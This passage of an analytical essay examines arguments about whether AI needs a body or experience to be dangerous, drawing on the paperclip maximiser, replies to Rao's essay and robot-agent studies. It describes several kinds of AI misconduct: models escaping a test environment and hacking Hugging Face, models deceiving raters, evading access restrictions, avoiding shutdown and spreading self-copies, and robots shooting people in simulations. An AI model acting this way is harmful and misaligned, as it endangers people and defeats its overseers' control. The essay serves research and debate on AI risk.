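Venkatesh Rao gives one version of this view in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a 2022 newsletter essay. He shares the ordinary fears about AI, such as a program misreading an X-ray or a bad software update causing a pile-up of self-driving cars, but he argues against the fear of a superintelligence with aims of its own. He thinks people arrive at that fear by taking poorly understood words for human traits, such as "intentionality" and "general intelligence", and imagining a machine with far more of those traits.

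The essay borrows a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat. There is something it is like to be a bat, at least for the bat, and presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. In the sense that the special fear requires, words like "intelligence" and "intention" apply to a machine only if there is something it is like to be that machine.
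2. There is something it is like to be a machine only if its experience is "worldlike", so that it can sort what it perceives into itself and a world outside it.
3. A robot could have worldlike experience, because it meets the actual world. A model trained on text and images from the internet could not, because this data isn't about a world in the way that an infant's visual field is.
4. The special fear therefore makes no sense when applied to such models, including much bigger ones.

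Rao imagines replacing a salamander's neurons with silicon circuits, a few at a time, and accepts that the resulting robot might have experiences. Robots have an advantage over text models because they can be situated and embodied. A *situated* AI has a particular position in space and time, and a boundary between it and everything else. An *embodied* AI is made of matter that it cares about, which it may try to protect, enlarge or keep going.

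The paperclip maximiser is not embodied in Rao's sense, whatever it is made of. The factory agent, for example, valued its body only as a means and melted it down on the last day. An AI that was embodied in Rao's sense would, by definition, want to protect itself and perhaps to grow. The paperclip argument is meant to show that these wishes would follow from an unrelated goal.

A robot body is only one route to worldlike experience. Rao allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program has no body, but its training had a clear order and structure. The objection to text models is therefore mainly about their training data.

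### Danger without experience

The steps of the paperclip argument describe what a system computes and what happens as a result, so they don't use the premise about experience. For example, the Game of Life computer fills the board with blocks whether or not it experiences anything.

A commenter in an online discussion of the essay made this point with an imaginary search. An absurdly powerful computer simulates every possible design for an industrial robot, together with its effects on the world, and picks the one whose effects come closest to a target. That design would be extremely good at achieving the target and at persuading people to build it. On this view, intelligence is whatever makes such a search feasible. Finding the right design among a trillion takes about half a trillion tests on average if they are checked one by one, but only about 40 if each test rules out half of the remaining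 designs. The commenter's real-world example was evolution, which has no experiences or plans but keeps producing deadly viruses.

Rao warns against treating the number of moves a program can look ahead as a measure of general intelligence. By that measure, a printed bus timetable looks a thousand moves ahead. One critic replied that the timetable can't correct itself when roadworks close the route, but no open-loop plan can correct itself, and some of those are dangerous. A better reply is that the timetable didn't do the planning. Somebody compared possible routes and chose one, and the timetable can't produce a different plan for a different goal.

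*Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a LessWrong reply to Rao, points out that the researchers who worry most about AI don't assume it will be conscious. In a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, developers train a network on many kinds of work by rewarding results that people rate highly. The network learns to plan and learns how its raters think. It could then deceive them even if it had no experiences.

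Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple kind of intention, because we can say exactly what that means. We can also say exactly what it means for a program to choose the output that leads to the most blocks, which counts against the possible reply that "plan" and "deceive" are meaningless without experience. If the premise about experience were true, no machine without experience could have a final goal, and that step of the argument would fail. But it is hard to see what evidence could establish the premise, because there is no agreed test for experience. A machine that behaves as if it had a goal also causes the same damage whether or not it really has one.

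### What internet text is about

The premise about training data is easier to test as a claim about world models. If internet text isn't about the world, a model trained on it should be unable to predict the effects of its actions, and the paperclip maximiser argument would fail at the step that requires a world model.

Rao's reason is that distance gives structure to human experience. We can handle what is close, walk around what is further off and only look at the stars. Scraped text has an order but no space, bodies or physics, so he thinks it could give a model at best a dreamlike experience. Such a model might be dangerous in the way a confused person with a brick is, but he does not think it could become a superhuman agent.

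Another commenter replied that the internet is full of webcams, seismographs and satellites, as well as robot arms, traffic lights and railway switches. A program connected to all of them would have more input channels and actuators than any human. This is a good reply if the question is what a finished system could do, but Rao was talking about how the system learns. As Nesov argued about the Game of Life computer, an input channel helps only an agent that already knows how to interpret it. A program that had learned nothing about the world from text would not know what a seismograph's readings meant.

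Writing usually describes the world, so someone who has never seen a train can learn from a map and a timetable how to get to Leeds. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) take a demanding view of embodiment but see nothing uniquely informative about physical movement. They argue that a program without a body can learn about cause and effect from a large enough set of relevant observations. A robot might learn faster because it can choose what to try, but they regard this as only a difference in efficiency.

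A recent incident also counts against the claim that a system needs a robot body to act effectively. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped an internal testing environment. They reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million AI models. The incident took place on computers, so it is weaker evidence about mines and factories. It also does not cleanly test Rao's claim about scraped data, because developers now train such models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

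In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an August 2026 newsletter piece written with AI assistance, Rao accepts that the agents planned autonomously but says nobody has shown "goal autonomy", meaning that they invented an independent final goal. The distinction is useful, but the paperclip argument requires only autonomous planning. In Bostrom's version, programmers give the machine its goal by mistake, and the machine works out how to achieve it.

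### If a body is needed, people can build one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted for the sake of argument that a powerful AI needs a robot body. He argued that people can build robots, so somebody would eventually train an AI in one, and the body would not stop it from wanting to crush humanity or from succeeding. Nor would the body stop the AI from copying itself, since the copies could have virtual bodies in a simulation. Byrnes asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to.

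Rao allows in the essay that an AI with the right kind of training might pose a real alignment problem, but puts the chance at about that of discovering that ghosts are real. Rao goes further in the reply to Byrnes, arguing that even an AI with full worldlike experience would be an ordinary engineering risk, comparable at most to sharks or the virus that causes COVID-19. The main reason given is that the world is hard to deal with and extra computation helps less and less. An agent with 100 times a human's computing power would not be 100 times as effective, and humans may already be close to the limit.

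If this is right, the step about conflict with people fails, because no AI would be powerful enough to displace us. We could test it by checking whether AI performance on practical tasks levels off near the human level as computing power grows. But many machines limited in this way could still be powerful together. Ten thousand machines, each as good as a skilled engineer, would do ten thousand years of engineering in a year. Rao thought his critics relied too heavily on phrases like "instant self-replication", and copying is indeed slower and more expensive because each copy needs chips and electricity. But a paperclip maximiser would have reason to acquire those anyway.

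Ordinary risks can also be large. Rao's own examples of ordinary technological risks include nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world. He means that engineers can manage AI in the usual way, by finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* objects that his examples are too different from AI. Bridges mostly fail one at a time and don't deceive their inspectors. Trading algorithms are a closer match, because they are opaque and connected to one another, so one failure can set off others. Engineers also need to survive a failure to learn from it. If a new kind of bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, they can study the wreck and build a better one, but they may not get a second attempt if the first badly misaligned AI has the same chance of doing permanent damage on a large scale.

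The same disagreement returned after the break-in at Hugging Face. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practices could have prevented it, and that talk of rogue machines lets the company avoid responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* notes that security professionals have compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the early internet. Careless engineering may well explain how the agents got out, but the paperclip argument is about what a capable agent would do if it had the opportunity, so this explanation does not refute any of the argument's five steps.

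Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing about robot safety, say that the implications of embodiment are largely unknown, but that a body may make an AI system much harder to shut off, isolate for testing or return to an earlier version. Even if Rao were right that only embodied AI could be dangerous, that would not mean embodied AI was manageable.

### A living thing's stake in the world

The enactive approach in cognitive science gives a more detailed reason to think that bodies matter. Michael Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with a living cell. The cell makes its own parts, including its membrane, and those parts keep it alive to make more. It dies if it can't take in what it needs and get rid of waste, so some differences in its surroundings matter to it, such as that between food and poison. Enactivists think that all cognition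 grows out of this. In their view, an organism notices what is relevant to it because it has something to lose, whereas people have to maintain a machine and tell it what matters.

Cannon accepts that the paperclip maximiser would be dangerous and uses the enactive view to propose a solution. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is. An AI more like us would therefore share more of our values. It would need a body, a place in a natural and social environment, tools that extend its reach, and a life that it could lose. Cannon concedes that this guarantees nothing, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. The AI might also lose the advantages of a tireless machine.

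A more serious problem with Cannon's proposal is that beings that find the same things relevant may still want them for themselves, as two foxes do when they fight over a rabbit. An AI with a life to lose would also value survival for its own sake, while a paperclip maximiser would give up its existence for enough paperclips. The proposal could therefore make self-preservation harder to remove.

A stronger enactive claim would block the paperclip argument's steps about the final goal and the world model, though Cannon does not use it in this way. One premise of the enactive approach is that life and mind always go together. Taken strictly, this means that a machine that isn't alive has no mind, and so no final goal of its own. It would also struggle to build a useful world model, because it couldn't tell which of countless facts to include.

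The best evidence for the strict version would be machines that kept failing in unfamiliar situations unless somebody told them what mattered. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against it, since the agents had to find useful weaknesses in systems they were never meant to reach. An enactivist could answer that the models got their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training data, but a sense of relevance acquired that way would be enough for the paperclip argument.

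### Having a body and keeping one

Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a truly embodied system takes part in building, repairing and redesigning its own body, and risks falling apart while doing so. A walking robot has a body but does not meet this standard. Like an image classifier, it turns inputs into outputs according to rules that engineers have fixed, even if its movements affect which inputs it gets. A program that could not move through space might therefore be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. They call today's robots "glamour muscles" because these machines imitate the look of life without helping to build or maintain their own bodies.

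Beaulieu and Kriegman's example of a machine with no stake in its body is a phone. If the battery runs out, the owner can plug the phone in the next day and it will work just as well. They are right about phones, which have no goal that an empty battery would frustrate. But the factory agent did have a goal. Switching it off would not have damaged its hardware, and the owner could have switched it on again a month later, but it would have made far fewer clips by the deadline. Its goal of making paperclips therefore gave it a reason to stay on, even though it had no separate stake in its body.

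This kind of embodiment could matter more for acquiring new senses. Beaulieu and Kriegman describe experiments from the 1950s by Gordon Pask, a pioneer of cybernetics. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and gave more energy for growth to those whose output responded to sound. The circuits became sensitive to vibration, although nobody had designed a part to detect it. By contrast, a robot's light sensor will never turn into a smoke detector, and Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a language model will not take up anything besides language unless experts modify it.

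If existing machines can't go beyond the inputs and outputs they were given, they will find it harder to improve their thinking and technology, two of the shared instrumental goals. But a machine can use its existing outputs to get new senses. The Game of Life program could use its fixed outputs to build a device with a nose, and a language model can use words to order a camera or write the software for one. To support this objection to the paperclip argument, we would need evidence that AI systems can't acquire new senses and tools in these indirect ways either.

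Beaulieu and Kriegman also suggest making machines depend on their users, so that a machine that stopped serving people would lose its powers and gradually dissolve. This would give people a way to control the machine, but also give it a strong reason to control them, much as AIXI might threaten the teacher who gives it rewards.

### Software and the machine that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, criticises theories like AIXI's for a different reason. Bennett thinks that AI theorists repeat Descartes's mistake about mind and body when they treat intelligence as a property of software. Software is only a way of arranging hardware, and it does nothing until some machine interprets it. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism". If f₁ is a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it and f₃ the world, the result is

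f₃(f₂(f₁)),

so nobody can say how well f₁ will perform without knowing f₂.

For AIXI, f₂ is the universal computer that runs its guesses about the world. A guess that is short on one such computer, and so gets a lot of weight, may be long on another. The choice of computer makes little difference to a learner that only predicts, because a different computer adds only a limited number of mistakes and the learner soon corrects them. It can matter more for an agent that acts, which may never discover its mistake.

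Suppose button A always gives a reward of ½. Button B would give 1 every time, but on one universal computer, the false guess that B ends all reward forever is 20 bits shorter than the true one. AIXI gives the false guess about a million times as much weight, so it presses A forever. Both guesses predict the same reward from A, so AIXI never gets evidence against the false one. A spectator who started with the same beliefs and saw someone else press B would correct them at once. On a computer where the true guess was shorter, AIXI would press B straight away. Bennett quotes a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that this dependence on the choice of computer undermines every existing claim that AIXI is optimal.

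Bennett's alternative treats the agent as part of its environment. The agent's body gives it a limited vocabulary of facts, and it learns by choosing the least specific rule that still gives the right results. Suppose the vocabulary has ten facts that can all be true together. A rule that mentions two of them is compatible with 2⁸ = 256 fuller descriptions, while one that mentions five is compatible with only 32. If both rules fit the examples so far, the agent should prefer the one that mentions two. In experiments that Bennett cites, rules chosen this way generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the simplest rules. But reaching the theoretical upper limit of intelligence would require searching infinitely many possible vocabularies and so, in effect, infinitely many kinds of body.

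This affects the choice step of the paperclip argument. If Bennett is right, no program is the best chooser on every machine, and AIXI is not proof that an ideal paperclip maximiser could exist as pure software. But the argument requires only one machine that chooses well, and that machine can be a program together with its hardware.

Bennett's point would be more damaging if the same software behaved very differently on different computers. An AI could then not rely on copies of itself, and we would learn little about its behaviour on one machine by testing it on another. Engineers work hard to prevent such differences, so a chess program that searches to a fixed depth will normally choose the same move on a laptop as on a server. Moving a program from a chat window to a robot is harder, because the robot changes what the program's outputs do and what its inputs mean.

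## Language models, from text alone to robot bodies

A language model in a chat window controls nothing, and in its simplest form it only predicts text. A LessWrong post from 2022, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, describes how such a model might still set off something that behaves like a paperclip maximiser. Developers have since connected language models to web browsers, command lines and robots, so we can compare the story with what real models do.

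### A question about paperclips

The model in the story has better intuition than any human, but it seems to lack everything a dangerous agent needs. Its training gave it no reason to develop goals. It keeps no memory between answers, and each step of its thinking amounts to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date, where it is running or who is using it. It can identify itself as a language model only because the text at the start of the conversation describes it as one.

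Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs the code.

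To write this program, the model needs only the information that language models can turn ideas into simple code and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. It doesn't need a goal of becoming an agent. The program is an open-loop plan because it never checks whether an idea worked. The version printed in the post misspells the name of the variable that holds each idea, so the model would receive repeated requests with the idea left blank.

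The owner reads the program and decides not to run it. The post then describes what could have happened if the owner had run it. The program might crash, send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders. Or one copy of the model might detect that the copies are badly coordinated, and write code that keeps track of the time and passes information to later copies. Those copies write more programs, which spread to other computers on the local network. One group of programs starts recording its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. In this scenario, a model that can't see its results produces programs that can, much as the blind Game of Life computer built a device with a nose.

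The individual programs can be quite unreliable. If the model writes 20 programs and each has a 10 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is about 88 per cent. But if they share a mistake, such as a misspelled variable, they all fail.

According to the post's conclusion, the danger lies in finding extremely good answers to broad questions, and an agent is just a convenient way of putting those answers into practice. The agent can be as crude as a few scripts that keep calling a capable model.

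### What readers objected to

One commenter replied that most highly optimised answers are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom takes great skill, but the result is only a number. The post's author answered that this question is safe because it leaves so little room for different answers, while "How do I get the most paperclips?" leaves room for nearly anything that could happen by tomorrow. On this view, the danger depends on the question as much as on the model, and asking a brilliant model a narrow question could be safer than asking a good model a broad one.

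Another reader couldn't see how a model with no concept of itself could notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. The answer was that the model's prompt can contain this information. A program written by an earlier copy of the model might give it a prompt with a description of the whole system, a list of the available tools and a question about what to do next. The model then only has to continue the text sensibly. This is a good reply because a prompt is an input channel, and a model can use facts about itself from the prompt even if its training never covered them.

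A more sceptical commenter thought it misleading to separate planning from acting, because real agents have to think while they act. The author pointed out that the programs in the story do produce their actions one step at a time. The commenter's other criticism, that the post read more like a story than an argument, is fair. The short program is plausible, but the worst outcome needs a series of later improvements, and nobody has shown that those are likely.

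The story's owner is also unusually careful. One reader mentioned a hobbyist's tool that connected GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to a computer's command line. The reader predicted that somebody would build a version that ran the model's code at the press of a button.

### From the story to working agents

Companies now sell what the story's program was trying to build. In a typical language-model agent, the model issues a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. The agent can keep notes and revise its plans. Its prompt describes its tools and task, which gives it some of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. The model in the story seemed safe partly because it had no memory and knew nothing about its situation, but these agents have memory and know something about theirs.

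A model that gives safe answers in conversation may still act unsafely when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that many safety tests still judge only a model's text, although the model may be part of a system that can change things. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, though Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. These cases support a modest version of the claim about instrumental goals, that an agent with an ordinary task may take unwanted steps to finish it, but they don't show an agent gathering resources without limit.

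### What a capable agent has to know

An agent also needs a world model, and Rao argued that text from the internet isn't about a world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues instead assumed that an agent could achieve many different goals, and worked out what it must have learned.

Their worlds are Markov decision processes like the factory's, but the agent receives a goal instead of a fixed reward. The goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the store, then the press, then the yard", or a choice between two sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal with sequences of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

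Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices alone reveal how its world works. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Somebody who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose a press makes a good paperclip with probability P, and the agent runs it 100 times. The agent can meet its goal by getting more than k good clips or by getting k or fewer, but it must commit to one of these with its first action. If P is 0.7, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "k or fewer" when k is 90, switching when k is around 70. By varying k, we can find P without looking inside the agent.

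If P is 50 per cent and the agent's failure rate is 10 per cent, goals with 101 sub-goals reveal P to within about 7 percentage points, and goals with 10,001 reveal it to within one. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still needs a model accurate to about 7 points if its goals have 1,001 sub-goals. The model can be less reliable for rare events. If P is 1 per cent, the error with 101 sub-goals can be 1.5 points, so the agent may not know that the event is possible.

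Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, that the world's laws never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out irreversible changes, so the theorem doesn't cover the factory, where the agent could melt itself down, or a world where people can die. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

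Some agents need no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the result of its next action while its choices reveal nothing about P, the probabilities of what each action will lead to. For agents with multi-step goals, they stress that their theorem shows only that information about P is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

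This makes Rao's claim easier to test, though it doesn't prove that training on text produces a capable agent. If a model trained mostly on text can reach many goals that take many steps in some part of the world, it must have learned how that part works, as far as the theorem's assumptions hold there. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a useful world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. A language model could therefore know a great deal about software but little about crockery.

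### Robots that a language model can control

Crockery is a weak point for language models that control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis connected language models to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

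OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes in 90 attempts made it into the dishwasher rack, and no model got all the laundry into the washing machine. The results are consistent with the models having a patchy world model, though some of the failures may come from clumsy control of the hands.

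Results like these depend on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a previously trained controller.

Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a model that turns what a robot sees and the instructions it receives into movements. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96 per cent. DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts.

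*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, suggests that language-model agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot or device as a tool. It lists slow responses and doubtful reliability as current limits. If the essay is right, an AI that started with only text could gain actuators without anyone building a body for it.

### The same model with and without feedback

Some tests keep the model the same but remove part of what it perceives. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷* on simulated robot tasks in which researchers removed one source of information at a time. When the model no longer received reports of how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58. In a separate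 test with four layouts of a block and a box, the full system succeeded in all four. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in two, and in the others it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed move.

This loss is modest compared with the worst cases for a blind planner, but the model still had its camera. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a larger difference on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it worked from camera images, and 25 per cent of the time when it chose from ready-made movements using text descriptions. The second test was easier, which makes the lower score more surprising, but the model also had less freedom in how it moved, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from not seeing.

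Text can also make a task look easier than it is. *BT-Agent* (2026) compares the same agents, running on a fairly small language model, in a text description of a home and in a visual simulation of it. Only 168 of about 293 successes in text (57 per cent) were also successes in the simulation. In one case, parts of the system gave conflicting answers about whether a wallet was visible in a picture, and the agent kept failing to record the wallet. This problem doesn't arise in a text world, because the description includes the wallet's location.

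### Knowing that something is dangerous

A model can also know in conversation that something is dangerous and do it anyway when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank into water. They kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the way each model received information and gave its answer. These are the results in text and simulation:

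| What the model does | What it receives | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a user instructions | Names of the objects | 73% |
| Describes its plan as a robot | Names of the objects | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | Text, no images | 25% |
| Moves the gripper | Camera images | 19% |
| Moves the gripper | Camera images and names of the objects | 18% |
| Moves the joints | Camera images | 19% |

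Most of the fall in refusals comes when the model goes from describing a plan to writing a program, before it has a camera. Adding senses or control of the robot's individual movements makes little further difference. Missing information can't explain the fall either, because models given both the images and the names refused no more often than models given only the images.

On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18 per cent of the 612 trials in which they moved the gripper. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the robot. In 174 runs, models went ahead with the can and the burner without mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, though the same models cited these dangers in text.

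The models saw new camera images throughout each task but seldom used them to reconsider whether it was safe. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image. An agent that decides only once, at the start, whether an action is safe can therefore behave almost as if it were following an open-loop plan, even while it receives new images.

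*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) divides the change from chat to robot into smaller steps. Each of its eleven tasks has an innocent instruction and a danger in the scene. In one, somebody asks the robot to put anything that needs to be kept cold into a reagent fridge, and one of the items is a Salmonella culture. The model always has the information that reveals the danger.

Across six models, unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent when the model controlled a simulated arm and saw the result of each command. Telling the model that it was the robot, instead of asking it to advise one, had no measurable effect. Replacing the written scene with an image added 11 percentage points, asking for a plan in robot commands added 8, giving feedback after each command added 7, and using the simulated arm added 9. With only eleven tasks, Alt could distinguish only the effect of the image from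 chance.

The whole increase came from three models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers set by training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent. The three closed models showed no measurable change, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10 per cent. Sun and colleagues also tested both of those OpenAI models in simulation, and every model in their tests refused less often once it controlled the robot. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and Sun and colleagues counted refusals, while Alt counted dangerous actions that the model carried out. Together they suggest that a body alone does not make a model unsafe, and that the outcome depends on training and on how the model is connected to the robot.

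In Alt's tests, models had noted the danger in 73 per cent of the cases where they then acted unsafely. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) likewise found that models were much better at answering questions about household hazards than at dealing with them. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues attribute more of the failures to poor understanding of the surroundings. They tested Claude models in six everyday situations designed to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

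These experiments weaken any argument that a good world model in text is enough for safe action. They are also poor evidence for the paperclip argument, because a robot that heats a can of compressed air when told to is following an instruction too readily, not pursuing a goal at people's expense.

### A drive, a role or an instruction

Another test comes closer to the paperclip argument. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models control a simulated robot and told them only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. This looks like the argument's last step, in which an agent removes a person who is in its way.

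But in another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and shooting the attacker did nothing for the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon still shot him in 20 of 30 runs, and GPT-5.6 fired in at least one, so the goal of finishing the task can't explain all of the shootings. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may predict that a gun will be fired. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, although the protester was just as much in their way. As Thorstad would expect, having an instrumental reason for an action doesn't determine whether a model takes it.

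Behaviour that looks like a drive therefore has at least three possible explanations. The model may have worked out that the action serves its goal, as the factory agent did. It may be imitating people or fictional machines in its training text. Or it may be doing what it infers the prompt's writer wants. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, including some to avoid being shut down. Because the dilemmas were fictional, any of the three explanations could apply.

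Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of simple creatures that live on a grid and gather food. The prompt describes the surroundings and the possible actions but never tells the agent to survive. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 area around itself and can send messages slightly further. It uses one unit of energy per step if it stays still, two if it moves and 150 if it reproduces, and it dies when it has none left. Walking therefore prolongs its life only if it finds enough food. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old.

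An agent that looks for food in this world hasn't been told to stay alive, but it could be imitating what it has read about games, where a player is supposed to keep their energy above zero. The agent also has no stated goal that survival would serve, so it's hard to tell from this design whether it seeks energy as a means to something else.

Changing one thing at a time would help separate the explanations. Experimenters could replace "energy" and "death" with neutral labels, keeping the rules but removing the resemblance to a game. If the agents then stopped gathering food, they had probably been imitating players. Experimenters could also give the agents a goal that dying early would serve, such as leaving as much food on the grid as possible. An agent that valued survival only as a means would stop eating, while one with a habit of surviving would continue. Even then, it would be hard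 to tell whether an agent was pursuing a goal or following its prompt, because the goal came from the prompt. The fictional program's goal of making paperclips likewise came only from its owner's request.

Telling an imitator from a planner mainly helps predict when the damage will happen. An imitator is most dangerous in situations that resemble its training text, and a change of wording may stop it. A planner will work out that somebody is in its way however people describe the situation.
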